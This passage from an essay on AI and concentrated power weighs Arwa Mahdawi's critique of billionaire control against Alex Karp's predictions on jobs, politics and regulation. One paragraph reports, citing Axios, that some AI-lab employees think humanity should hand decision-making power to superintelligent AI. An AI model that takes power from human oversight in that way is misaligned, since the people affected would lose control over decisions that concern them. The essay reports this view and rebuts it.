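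Some employers say they want humanities graduates more than before. Fortune quotes Robert Goldstein, an executive at the investment company BlackRock, who said in 2024 that it was recruiting people who had studied "things that have nothing to do with finance or technology". It also quotes Bob Sternfels, the head of the consultancy McKinsey, who said the firm was looking again at liberal arts students after giving them less priority. These remarks are weak evidence about hiring, but hardly weaker than Karp's.

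Mahdawi replies to Karp that manual jobs are not safe either, and history supports her. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by about 0.4% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Men in factories bore much of that loss. Newer machines can also do more varied work. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a factory has to buy, install and repair each robot, whereas an office can start using a new AI model the same day. Electricians probably have less to fear than junior programmers for the next few years, but Karp has no good reason to expect that to last.

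Losing economic power, which is what Karp predicted, is also different from losing political power, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. Manhattan helped to make Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, mayor of New York, and Fortune reported that in the June 2026 primaries it "voted his way again", though Manhattan would lean left without AI. Angelo (2026), in *The ‘Wired Belt’ may be the next frontier of American political power*, draws on a Tufts University index of 784 occupations and suggests that laid-off suburban professionals could become the defining figures of American politics, as laid-off factory workers were before them, and that their demands may be harder to ignore. Hart-Landsberg also sees signs that AI is producing a resistance able to change the political landscape.

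An oligarch who hoped to get rid of troublesome voters by automating their jobs might therefore make them angrier instead. Even so, Mahdawi has a point about influence between elections. People with good salaries give to candidates, pay for newspapers and support campaign groups. When super PACs can spend tens of millions of dollars on a few races, a group that loses its income also loses some of its political influence.

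### Who should decide instead

Mahdawi objects to a handful of billionaires directing AI whatever the results, so her wider claim doesn't depend on whether Karp is right about American jobs. She has been clearer about this objection than about what should replace them. In June 2026, in *How will AI sycophancy change us?*, she wrote about chatbots that flatter their users and technology leaders with an almost religious faith in AI. The same month, in *Thank God for Pope Leo*, she presented Pope Leo XIV as a counterweight to authoritarian politics and unregulated AI. In his first encyclical, the pope had called for AI to be "disarmed and regulated in the service of humanity", in the words of Wagman (2026). Mahdawi's praise for Leo puts her on the side of regulation but doesn't commit her to any particular law.

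Supporters of binding regulation have been more specific. They want governments to set conditions that companies cannot waive. The new state laws do a little of this, but they still let companies decide whether to build or release a model. A licensing law would give that decision to a public body, which would need staff who understand the models as well as the developers do.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a stake in AI companies. This would give citizens a share of the profits and, if the shares carried votes, some say over what the companies do. It would also give the government a financial reason to regulate them less strictly. The effect would depend largely on who holds the shares. When the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, power moved from a company to the White House, which is not what most critics of oligarchy want.

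Sanders has also called for a national pause on building data centres. A pause is simple to understand and enforce, and local campaigns have shown that voters like the idea. But it would leave existing data centres with their current owners, and could make them more valuable by keeping rivals out. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support communities that question whether a data centre would do more good than harm. But in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), first published in the Guardian, they worry that the fight obscures a larger danger, the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies, and their view of that danger is close to Mahdawi's.

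### Would anyone else do better?

Defenders of the industry can point out that its leaders disagree with one another. They argued over regulation in September 2026 and over human control of AI in November. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told critics that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. In July, Karp had attacked the leading AI developers, complaining about their relationship with the government and calling their prices a "wealth tax" on business, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*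 (2026).

Competition among them limits what any one can do, but it doesn't give the public a part in the decision. The Substack writer jodi7768, in *Missing from the Future*, complained in the spring that "feuding tech lords and their billionaire backers" were setting the direction of the future while the left was busy with data centres. Someone who shares Mahdawi's view could add that the November quarrel was about a question for all of humanity, and that most people heard of it only because Axios ran a story.

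Some executives ask for limits on themselves. Amodei, whom Wagman quotes as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", has also said that he and other AI leaders should not decide the technology's future. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These statements largely concede Mahdawi's claim, but they are promises by people who can change their minds. Brockman was also, at the time, one of the largest donors to the campaign against state AI laws.

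Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better answer to Mahdawi. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models. A few Americans can hardly monopolise something that a university or a small company can run on its own machines. But it is still mostly large companies that pay to train each new version, and in this case they operate under a Chinese government that strictly controls speech. Free models also make propaganda even cheaper to produce, for autocrats among others.

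A remaining objection is that governments abuse control too, and events in the weeks before the column strengthened it. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Mathews (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* that Karp denied there had been any prospect of domestic surveillance. Either way, a private company was trying to restrain an elected government, and many people who distrust billionaires sided with the company.

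The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, would say that companies and the state now build up power together through exclusive contracts and land deals, so the choice between them is false. Mahdawi has reason to agree. In a July 2026 column on staff turnover in Trump's cabinet, she argued that the president was gathering power by using acting officials, whom the Senate does not confirm. On that view, moving control of AI from the companies that supply Karp's customers to the White House would not solve the problem. Public control would have to come through legislatures, courts and regulators whom the president cannot dismiss at will. Her July column was partly about Supreme Court decisions that have reduced the number of such regulators.
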